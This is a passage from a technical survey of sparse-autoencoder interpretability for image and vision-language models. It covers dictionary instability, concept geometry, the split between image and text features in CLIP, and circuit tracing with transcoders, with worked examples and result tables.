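A deeper cause of the instability may be the assumption, built into sparse autoencoders, that each concept is a single direction. If some concepts have another shape, no set of directions is exactly right, and each run may approximate the shape differently.

In their DINOv2 survey, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which they derive from how attention works. The weights in an attention head are never negative and sum to one, so the head's output for each token lies in the convex hull of the vectors it mixes. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls, which is the set of all sums of one point from each hull.

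For example, suppose one head mixes the points (0, 0) and (2, 0), and a second mixes (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the weights are 25% and 75% in the first head and equal in the second, the outputs are (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which add up to (1.5, 0.5). Across all possible weights, the sums fill a rectangle two units wide and one unit high.

Under the hypothesis, a token's vector is a sum of a few such mixtures. One mixture might place it among animals, close to "rabbit", while others place it among colours and positions. The corners of each region, called archetypes, serve as the features. In the example, steering by pushing a vector to the right would make sense only until the vector reaches the edge of the rectangle, because no attention weights could produce a vector beyond it. Steering towards an archetype would avoid this problem.

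The mathematics of a single attention step is sound, but the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes for all images, and the vectors that a head mixes change with every image. The residual stream also contains the output of the MLPs, which don't compute weighted averages.

Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as "compatible evidence, not proof". Points on a straight line between two DINOv2 tokens soon leave the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays inside it. Many kinds of curved structure would give the same result. They also found that mixtures of only ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the tokens as well as a sparse autoencoder. But the archetypes are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to serve every image. The tokens within an image also vary mainly along a few dimensions, so other compact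 descriptions might do equally well.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary, because shifting every corner of one region by a vector and every corner of another by the opposite vector leaves all the sums unchanged.

### Concepts within concepts

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep the directions but change how the autoencoder chooses among them. They assume that concepts form hierarchies, in which directions at different levels are at right angles while those at the same level may overlap. "Animal" would then be at right angles to "dog", but "dog" and "wolf" could point in similar directions.

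An ordinary encoder computes every feature's activation from the same input, so an image of a dog partly activates "wolf" as well. Their autoencoder instead uses Matching Pursuit, the one-at-a-time method that Chiaburu and colleagues also tested. It comes from signal processing and works as follows:

```
r = x − b
repeat T times:
    j   = the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with r
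    s   = d_j · r
    z_j = z_j + s
    r   = r − s d_j
```

Here b is a bias, the directions d_j have length one, and r is the part of the input that the features chosen so far have not reconstructed. For example, if animal = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0) and wolf = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the input 3 animal + 2 dog is (3, 2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 3, 2 and 1.6, so an ordinary encoder with these weights and no bias would activate "wolf" fairly strongly. Matching Pursuit first chooses "animal" and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 2, 0). It then chooses "dog" and subtracts that too, which leaves zero, so "wolf" stays inactive.

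Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial concepts, 11 parents and 9 children. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the children's directions with their parents'. The Matryoshka design separated parents from children but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching Pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the sibling relations as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. It also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active features on CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer.

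The artificial data had exactly the structure that the design assumes, so the first result shows that the design works when that assumption holds. The results on real encoders show that choosing features in sequence is efficient. They are weaker evidence that image encoders store concepts in such hierarchies, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its directions are wrong, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data. Matching Pursuit is also a greedy method, so it never changes an earlier choice. Costa and colleagues say that they aimed to test what a different assumption would reveal, not to propose a superior autoencoder.

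### Curved concepts

Some concepts vary continuously, as hue does around a circle and temperature does along a scale. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that models often represent such concepts as manifolds, which are smooth and often curved shapes with few dimensions. They found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

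An autoencoder can represent a manifold with a few features that span the space containing it, or it can tile the manifold with features that each cover one stretch. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates tiling with autoencoders of 4, 8 and 24 features trained on a circle. Adding features improves the fit because each one covers a smaller arc, so a large autoencoder might use many features on one common manifold and miss rarer concepts.

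Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features share each manifold. On the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit. The team could partly recover the manifolds' shapes by grouping features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other, but not by grouping features with similar directions.

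They suggest that manifolds help explain why dictionaries differ between seeds, since a circle has many equally good tilings. For example, eight features could each cover an arc of 45 degrees, and another run could produce the same tiling rotated by 22.5 degrees. Each direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, well above Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7, but the paired features would be active together on only half of each arc. If the activations are constant within an arc, ρ is 0.5, and Li's formula gives a layer error of 1.08. Rotated tilings could therefore explain why similar features have different effects. They can't easily explain features with no close counterpart, although more complicated shapes could allow dictionaries to differ more.

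There is less evidence for vision, because these experiments used a language model. The DINOv2 survey contains one clear example, in which information about a patch's position collapses to a two-dimensional sheet in the final layers. The survey's three position features, for left, right and bottom, may be a compact description of this sheet, since three directions are the fewest that can span a plane when activations can't be negative. If so, autoencoders handle at least one continuous property of images well.

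### When an unstable dictionary is good enough

Paulo and Belrose propose treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Bhalla and colleagues also argue against rejecting autoencoders because of a mismatch between directions and manifolds. They reason that a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must also preserve their geometry, even if it spreads a shape over many features.

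The instability matters more for some claims than for others. If a researcher finds a feature for snow and shows that removing it stops a classifier from recognising huskies, that result is a fact about the classifier, even if no other seed produces the same feature. Instability is a bigger problem for claims about a whole dictionary. Counting how many concepts a model has, or concluding that it lacks one, requires evidence from several seeds.

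Checking individual features against other seeds takes fairly little compute once the extra autoencoders exist. Li found that the layer error alone correctly predicted whether an ablation would carry over for about 99% of pairs. On DINOv2's layer 6, computing this error added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about one second for running the remaining layers. Some predictions were wrong, including one for a pair that matched closely at the edited layer but repeatedly differed at the output, so Li recommends running the full test on any edit whose final effect matters.

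## Do images and text share the same features?

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both its name and photographs of it. In CLIP's image and text vectors, however, an ordinary sparse autoencoder usually finds two separate features for a concept, such as one for pictures of zebras and another for captions about them. This split is partly due to CLIP, whose image and text vectors differ, and partly due to the autoencoder, since other designs find many more shared features in the same vectors.

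### Why image and text vectors stay apart

CLIP's training pulls each image towards its caption, yet a modality gap remains: on average, two images have more similar vectors than an image and a text do. Researchers often measure the gap as the distance between the two averages:

```
gap = ‖ average image vector − average text vector ‖
```

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew.

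CLIP's loss permits a gap between image and text vectors because it depends only on how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to other captions. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector describe the content and the third is 1 for images and −1 for text. A zebra photograph is (1, 0, 1), its caption is (1, 0, −1) and a caption about trains is (0, 1, −1). The photograph's dot product is 0 with its own caption and −1 with the train caption. Without the third number, the dot products would be 1 and 0, so the right caption scores 1 higher either way.

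The example shows why a gap can survive training, but not why it appears. Liang and colleagues, who identified the gap in 2022, proposed that each encoder initially produces a narrow cone of vectors and that training never merges the two cones. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), other researchers attribute the gap to the loss, too little training, or an imbalance of information in the training data. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) attributes it to the combination of the loss and the starting weights, while *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that a mechanistic explanation is still missing. Shifting the two averages together can make CLIP perform worse, so real vectors are not arranged as simply as those in the example.

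### Why one dictionary learns two zebras

If a concept has slightly different directions in images and texts, an autoencoder reconstructs both more accurately with two features than with one. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, calculated the cost of sharing. For a concept of strength z whose two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, the best shared feature points halfway between them:

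```
error with two features        = 0
error with one shared feature  = z² (1 − ρ) / 2
```

One pair of features for baseball, one for images and one for text, had a similarity of 0.58, so replacing them with a single shared feature would lose 21% of the squared length. Using two features loses nothing and keeps the activations just as sparse, because each input is either an image or a text and activates only one of them.

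The proof assumes an idealised autoencoder that activates a single feature per input. If several can be active, another solution is to have one feature for "this is an image", one for "this is a text", and a shared feature for each concept. A thousand concepts would then need 1,002 features instead of 2,000, although each input would activate two features instead of one. This works only if the difference between image and text directions is about the same for every concept.

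### How complete is the split?

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured the split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and a fourth model, AIMv2. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 4,096 features on the vectors of photographs and captions from COCO, then gave each feature a modality score:

```
modality score = average activation on images
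                 / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)
```

A feature scores 1 if it is active only on images, 0 if it is active only on texts, and 0.5 if it is equally active on both. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with some features around 0.5. The paper gives histograms but no percentage, and describes single-modality features as "almost all" of the features in one place and "most" in another. When the team weighted features by their activation, single-modality features made up nearly all of the total.

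The split is unlikely to be the result of a particular random seed. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the activation. Across five seeds, the average similarity between dictionaries was only 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the 512 most active ones. These active features also changed little when the team switched the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image. The unstable features included some for rare but recognisable concepts, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts.

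Separate features can still work together. To find pairs that do, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score:

```
bridge(i, j) = average of zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption) over matching pairs
               × cosine similarity of directions i and j
```

A text feature for bananas was linked to several image features, including ones for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. An image feature for surfboards was linked to several text features for different descriptions. These links suggest that text and image features don't simply match one to one. However, the score is based on an average product, so it favours features that are often active. Even two unrelated features can score highly if both are active on most inputs.

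Some of the split between image and text features comes from the autoencoder's cutoff. Suppose a zebra feature activates only when an input's value along its direction exceeds 1.0, and zebra photographs typically reach 1.1 while captions reach 0.9. The two hardly differ along this direction, yet the feature is active only on images. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many directions that were almost useless for telling images from texts, even though the features responded to only one of the two. But many of the most active features separated images from texts almost perfectly, so the cutoff can't explain the whole split.

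### Other autoencoders find more shared features

*From Flat to Hierarchical* repeated the measurement on CLIP's vectors for COCO images and captions, using a Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution. The modality scores were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle of the range. The paper suggests that the first features picked account for what is specific to images or text, leaving a remainder that is closer to shared content. In the earlier example, subtracting the third number from the vectors for the zebra photograph and its caption leaves the same vector for both.

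A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a feature has the same meaning in images and text. A feature that responded to photographs of zebras and to captions about trains could also score 0.5.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, addressed this by using matching pairs during training. They started from the Iso-Energy assumption, which says that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and texts. They then added a small reward to a Matching Pursuit autoencoder for activating the same features on an image and its caption:

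```
loss = reconstruction loss − β × average of z(image) · z(caption)
```

The activation vectors have length one here, and β is about 0.0001. On six CLIP-like models, most features were now shared and moderately active. A few very active features responded to only one kind of input and behaved like constant offsets, similar to the "this is an image" feature described above. Thomas Fel worked on this study and both earlier ones, including the first, whose result this study challenges.

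Since the reward encourages sharing, it could create shared features that CLIP doesn't have. In artificial data where concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the reward did not change how well the autoencoder recovered them. Where the directions were the same, the reward raised the accuracy of the recovered activation patterns from 29% to 52%.

In a stronger test, removing the single-modality features made the image and text vectors overlap almost completely and barely affected retrieval in five of the six models. The exception was CLIP ViT-B/32, where the team's measure of lost recall was 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 in the other models. These tests used vectors rebuilt by the autoencoder, so they exclude whatever it failed to reconstruct.

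Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features carry the entire alignment between images and texts. Their own figures are less clear-cut. This table gives the alignment explained by shared features, divided by the alignment explained by single-modality features:

| Model | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 |
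| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

A ratio of 1.48 means that single-modality features still account for about 40% of the explained alignment in SigLIP2.

### Two dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues think it is a mistake to force images and text to share directions. They trained one dictionary on images and another on text, then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features that tended to be active on matching images and captions. In four models, even when two paired features had a correlation above 0.8, they usually pointed in noticeably different directions.

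To compare methods, they represented each image and caption by its feature activations alone and searched for the right match. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One dictionary, Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One dictionary, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
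| Two dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse penalty is another way to encourage an image and its caption to activate the same features. Matching two dictionaries after training gave much better caption retrieval than either training method, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

This doesn't refute Dhimoïla and colleagues, though, because the two studies used different methods. Lee and colleagues added the Iso-Energy reward to a TopK autoencoder, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used Matching Pursuit, which finds more shared features even without a reward. For retrieval, Dhimoïla and colleagues compared rebuilt vectors, in which two features with similar directions still count as similar. Lee and colleagues compared lists of activations, in which separate features count as unrelated unless they have been paired.

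The two teams mainly disagree about whether a concept's image and text directions differ by an offset common to all concepts or in a way specific to each concept. The bias in each of Lee and colleagues' dictionaries can absorb a common offset, so the remaining differences suggest that the difference is concept-specific. But two dictionaries trained on the same images would also differ somewhat, and comparing their matched features would show how much of the image-text difference is training noise.

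For now, the split between image and text features seems to come from both the model and the dictionary. The modality gap exists before an autoencoder is trained, so CLIP does represent images and texts differently. But the number of single-modality features depends heavily on the autoencoder, so a count from one design isn't a property of CLIP itself.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built sparsity into CLIP's own training, so they didn't have to choose an autoencoder. They widened each encoder's final output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and passed it through a ReLU. They added no separate sparsity penalty, yet only about 365 features (0.66%) were active on average in the more accurate of their two large models.

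Most of these features responded to both images and words. The design itself encourages this:

```
similarity = Σ aᵢ bᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)        (a: image activations, b: text activations)
```

A feature that is active only on the image adds nothing to the sum but makes the image's vector longer. Since no activation is negative, this lowers the image's similarity to the right caption.

Shared features are also easier to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. One feature responded to photographs of dogs, dog logos and the printed word "dog". A "British" feature responded to images of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activated it were mostly city names. Most features already responded to both images and words after 1% of training, although their meanings could still change, as when one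 feature shifted from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham.

The sparse model was about as accurate as an ordinary model trained on the same data. It averaged 75.6% on six standard classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary model, though it was slightly worse on ImageNet itself. It ranked the right COCO caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. The sparse model's wider output adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which might explain some of its gains.

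Qin and colleagues show that a CLIP-like model can work well when images and text share most of its features. They caution that their findings don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP, which may organise its concepts differently.

### Naming features inside LLaVA

In a multimodal language model such as LLaVA, image tokens pass through the same layers as words, so one dictionary can cover both in the language model's residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a later version of LLaVA, with 256 features active per token. They automated the naming with a related model nine times as large:

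1. For each feature, they found the five images with the highest average activation among about 47,000.
2. They blacked out everything except the patches where the feature was most active.
3. The larger model described what the visible parts had in common, or reported that it could find no pattern.

To check a name, the team had a segmentation model outline the named thing in the same five images. They calculated a score by dividing the overlap between the outline and the feature's active region by the total area the two covered. The average score for 5,000 features was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. A correct name can still score low. For example, if a "train" feature is active on only a quarter of a train, the score is 0.25. But the random baseline is easy to beat, and testing a name on the images that produced it can't show whether it fits new ones. Human judges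 accepted 75% of the names in a small sample, while GPT-4o accepted 89% in a larger one.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a stricter test for MAIRA-2, a model for chest X-rays. GPT-4o named 16,299 of the 16,384 features, using 50 examples for each, and the researchers scored each name on 200 others. They gave GPT-4o only the text because they didn't trust it to read X-rays, so the names could easily miss a purely visual pattern.

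Zhang and colleagues found one feature that responded to pictures of people eating and to the word "hungry" printed in an image. Increasing the feature's activation while the model wrote a story from a text prompt made the story about greed. This suggests that the feature has related meanings for images and text, but it is a single example.

### Do text features work on image tokens?

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries trained on text alone with ones trained on both images and text. The difference was largest in Chameleon, a model that converts images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. On mixed inputs, the text-only dictionary activated about 24,800 features per token, compared with 50 for the mixed one, and its reconstructions were worse than replacing the activations with zeros. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the text-only dictionary still worked to some extent. The mixed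 one reconstructed better but activated twice as many features, so some of its advantage may come from being less sparse.

A text-only dictionary evidently misses much of what image tokens contain. To see which features in a mixed dictionary connect the two, Lou and colleagues took the text tokens and image tokens that activated each feature most, and compared their residual-stream vectors in order of rank:

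```
cross-modal weight = average over k of cos( k-th text token, k-th image token )
```

A high weight means the text and image tokens that activate the feature most strongly have similar vectors overall. Some similarity is automatic, because all of these tokens activate the same feature.

The team used the weights to choose training data, keeping the examples whose active features had the highest total weight. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 8% higher on a test of image conversations when fine-tuned on the top 20% of a dataset than when fine-tuned on all of it. The largest gain, 15%, came from fine-tuning on half of the data, chosen by a simpler filter that counted the features active on both text and image tokens. An existing filtering method that requires an extra model performed about as well. The weights are useful for choosing data, but this doesn't show that a feature has the same meaning in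 words and pictures.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes to keep the text dictionary and align LLaVA's visual tokens with it, then interpret the tokens using the text features. This could save researchers from naming a new set of visual features. But if the alignment alters what the language model receives, the feature names describe the adapted model and may not fit the original LLaVA.

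## Can features explain how an image model computes its answer?

A dictionary trained on one layer can show that a photograph activates features for fur, stripes and whiskers, but not how the model gets from those to "tabby cat". To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of features in successive layers and the causal links from earlier features to later ones and finally to the output.

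The idea of explaining a model's computation through its features comes from work on language models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because the units of earlier circuits, such as neurons and attention heads, are often polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small language model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path led from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another led from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path made "basketball" much less likely but affected the other path less, as the circuit predicted.

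Using features to explain a model's computation is harder for images because a vision transformer processes hundreds of tokens, and a feature on any one of them can influence features on all the others.

### Linking features across layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the problem by averaging each feature's activation over all the tokens. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer in CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Their graph has one node for each feature in each layer, plus an error node per layer for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

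Next, they estimated how much each link contributes to the model's score for a class:

```
importance(u → d) = (effect of d on m) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

u:   activation of a feature in one layer
d:   activation of a feature in the next layer
u′:  median activation of u across the dataset
m:   score for the class, minus the average score for all classes
```

Suppose a whisker feature has an activation of 3 on this image, which is 2 above its median of 1. If each unit of it raises a cat's-face feature by 0.5, and each unit of the face feature raises the score for "tabby" by 2, the link between the two features has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Both effects are gradients, and computing them is much faster than switching off every feature in turn. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the team corrected them with a method called LibraGrad.

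The last step is pruning. The method keeps the k features in the final layer that matter most for the class. It then works back to the first layer, keeping the k features in each layer with the strongest links to those already chosen.

### From fur to a tabby cat

In the model trained on class labels, the circuit for a photograph of a tabby cat looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Features in the circuit |
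|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fur texture |
| 2–5 | Whiskers |
| 8 | Whiskers, a cat's eye |
| 9 | A cat's face, stripes, animal fur |
| 10 | Tabby cat |

The whisker and eye features contribute to the face feature, while the stripe and fur features help the model identify the cat as a tabby. The same method can trace what activates a single feature instead of a class. For a curve detector in layer 3, the path runs from colour-contrast features to a line detector, then to a simpler curve detector, and then to the layer 3 detector itself. Researchers had already found similar steps in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, so the sequence is less likely to be an artifact of the method.

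The feature names in such a circuit are interpretations that people made by looking at the images and patches that activate each feature most. Han and colleagues showed that those patches don't always contain the cause of the activation. In every layer, the researchers and 16 people without expertise in interpretability rated features as easier to interpret than neurons, but the middle layers were harder to interpret than the early and late ones. Some features in the middle layers responded to things like the space between two objects.

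Each circuit also describes a single image. Two images from the same class shared more circuit features in later layers than in earlier ones, so for another image of a tabby, the model might compute the same final features from different earlier ones.

Still, the circuit for one image can reveal a cue that the model uses across a whole class. The circuit for a freight car included features for wheels, a container and graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and one misleading feature in each of six other classes. The model became better at separating real members of a class from images that showed only the misleading cue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. However, earlier work had identified these seven classes as having misleading cues, so the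 researchers knew what to look for.

### Does the reduced graph predict the model's answer?

A circuit is faithful if the model gives nearly the same class score when only the circuit's features keep their real activations:

```
faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with no features)
               / (score with full graph − score with no features)
```

If the full graph gives a score of 10, the empty one gives 2 and the circuit gives 8, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The team measured it on 1,500 ImageNet images:

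| Circuit | Class-trained model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Neurons, full method | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| Features, uncorrected gradients | 74% | 64% | 52% |
| Features, full method | 94% | 85% | 82% |

Features clearly make better circuits than neurons do. But each percentage summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to the whole dictionary. The circuit diagrams that people interpret may have only three features per layer, and we can't tell from the 94% how faithful those small circuits are.

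Two further tests provide weaker evidence. Removing the circuit eliminated more than 99% of the score on a similar summary measure, but removing random features eliminated 78% to 90%. Ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activations of its later features by about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The links therefore reflect real influence, but much of the effect would occur with almost any features.

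The error nodes are a more serious problem. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, green features dominate the early layers, round shapes appear in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The researchers found that the error node seemed to play a significant role between layers 8 and 9, so the circuit is incomplete at the step where the model goes from colour and shape to a particular kind of apple.

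### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

The links in the residual replacement model measure the total effect of one layer on the next, without showing what the attention step or the MLP does. Transcoders open up the MLP. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can take the place of the MLP's neurons. The direct link between two transcoder features is then simple to calculate:

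```
link(s → t) = activation of s × (direction of s · encoder weights of t)
```

The second factor is the same for every image, as Ding, Ma and colleagues point out in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026). The formula treats a rescaling step as linear and leaves out paths through attention, which need extra terms. Transcoders don't seem to reconstruct any worse than autoencoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two at equal sparsity in six settings in the image generator FLUX.1, and the transcoders' error was similar or slightly lower in all of them.

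A cross-layer transcoder goes further by letting each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two CLIP models with 12 layers each:

```
z_i  = sparse( x_i E_i )                        features in layer i
ŷ_j  = Σ_{i ≤ j}  z_i W_{i→j}                   predicted MLP output in layer j
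loss = Σ_j ‖ŷ_j − y_j‖²  +  λ Σ_j penalty(z_j)
```

Here x_i is the input of the MLP in layer i and y_j is the true output of the MLP in layer j. For example, the prediction for the third layer adds contributions from the features of the first three layers. Twelve layers need 78 W matrices. The team tried a JumpReLU version, which uses the penalty, and two TopK versions, which allow 128 active features per token and need no penalty. Averaged over the layers, the transcoders explained between 85% and 95% of the variance.

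### How accurate is CLIP after the replacement?

The real test is to run CLIP with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Errors can then accumulate, because each layer receives whatever the replaced layers before it produced. These are the accuracies with the standard TopK version:

| Model | Images | Original | CLS token only, all layers | All tokens, last 5 layers | All tokens, all layers |
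|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | COCO | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | COCO | 43.6% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-100 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% |

Replacing the MLP outputs for the CLS token alone barely lowers accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because the patch tokens still go through the original MLPs and attention passes their information to the CLS token. A complete explanation would need full replacement, which lowers accuracy by up to 11.5 percentage points. ViT-B/16 loses less, with a drop of only 1.2 points on ImageNet-100 using the JumpReLU version. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that its smaller patches may help by making each token simpler.

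Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in predictions that cancel out. On CIFAR-100, replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs throughout ViT-B/32 changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, yet 10% of individual predictions changed. Replacing the patch tokens' outputs instead changed 15% of predictions when applied to the last five layers and 35% when applied to all layers. A circuit usually explains one prediction, so these figures are more relevant to it than average accuracy.

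The cross-layer design didn't improve accuracy. Ordinary transcoders, each limited to its own layer, scored 70.1% on ImageNet-100 after full replacement in ViT-B/32, compared with 68.9% for the cross-layer version.

Ding and colleagues lost much less accuracy with ordinary transcoders. Replacing all 12 MLPs in another ViT-B/32 version of CLIP lowered its accuracy on icons for abstract concepts from 74.3% to 72.9%, and 90% of the predictions stayed the same. But their transcoders allowed 1,024 active features per token, eight times as many as Chatzoudis and colleagues did. That is more than the 768 numbers in the MLP output that the features describe.

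### What the remaining error means for an explanation

Language models have the same problem. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their small model matched the model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, with the easiest prompts excluded. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as a fixed error node. The resulting graph matches the model's output exactly only because of these added nodes.

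An error node has no incoming links, so the computation can't be traced back past it. An exact match with the model's output also doesn't show that the transcoder computes it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions, which were mostly correct.

Cross-layer transcoders can produce the same output as a model but compute it differently. CLIP's last MLP uses only its own input, whereas the transcoder can predict that MLP's output from features in much earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the predictions for the CLS token drew on many layers. On ImageNet-100, removing the most important layer's contribution to the final prediction lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. These results show which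 layers the transcoder relies on, but CLIP may distribute the computation across its layers differently.

Ding and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on a small circuit of features. They traced how CLIP recognises icons for concepts such as "angry", which an icon might depict with a face and fire. The circuits had an average of 162 features per image, out of about 590,000 across all layers. Disrupting these features made the right answer much less likely, while disrupting the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect.

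However, the circuit is far from sufficient for the answer. When the team kept it and disrupted everything else, the circuit did no better than a random set of features. Restoring the most active 3% of the outside features brought the score back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. If those percentages refer to all the outside features, 4% is about 23,600, or most of the features that are active on a typical image. The circuit is still necessary, because when the team replaced it with random features, restoring the others never brought the score back.

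### What decides where attention looks?

Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for the prompt. If the CLS token takes 40% of its information from a patch with whiskers, a graph built this way can show the whisker information reaching the CLS token, but not why that patch received a weight of 40%. A feature whose main role is to direct attention may hardly appear in the graph. For one prompt asking for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected attention.

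The vision methods have similar gaps. Chatzoudis and colleagues model only the MLPs, and the residual replacement model captures attention indirectly, through gradients. It also averages over tokens, which discards where each feature was active, so its graph would be the same whether the stripes were on the cat or the sofa. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces transcoder features through Google's multimodal language model Gemma 3 4B, and also fixes the attention weights. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the same model and warns that its samples were small.

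In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs instead of features. For each class, they took photographs and made copies with the object painted out. They then tested the connections between components one at a time, replacing each connection's value with the one from the edited copy and discarding the connection if the class score barely changed. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly full accuracy on the class. This method includes influences on attention because the heads recompute their attention weights from the altered inputs, but it doesn't show which concept a connection carries.

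Żukowska and colleagues also found that different samples of images from the same class gave different circuits. The overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.6 to 0.8. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each would share 80 at an overlap of 0.67. The researchers think the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class, in which case no single circuit fully explains how it does so.

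## Does changing a feature change what an image encoder recognises?

Removing a feature can change an image encoder's output in the way the feature's label suggests. For example, when researchers suppress a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's prediction changes to a greyer bird. But most single features have no such clear effect on CLIP, and the images that activate a feature are only a rough guide to the effect of changing it.

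### Ablating, clamping and adding a direction

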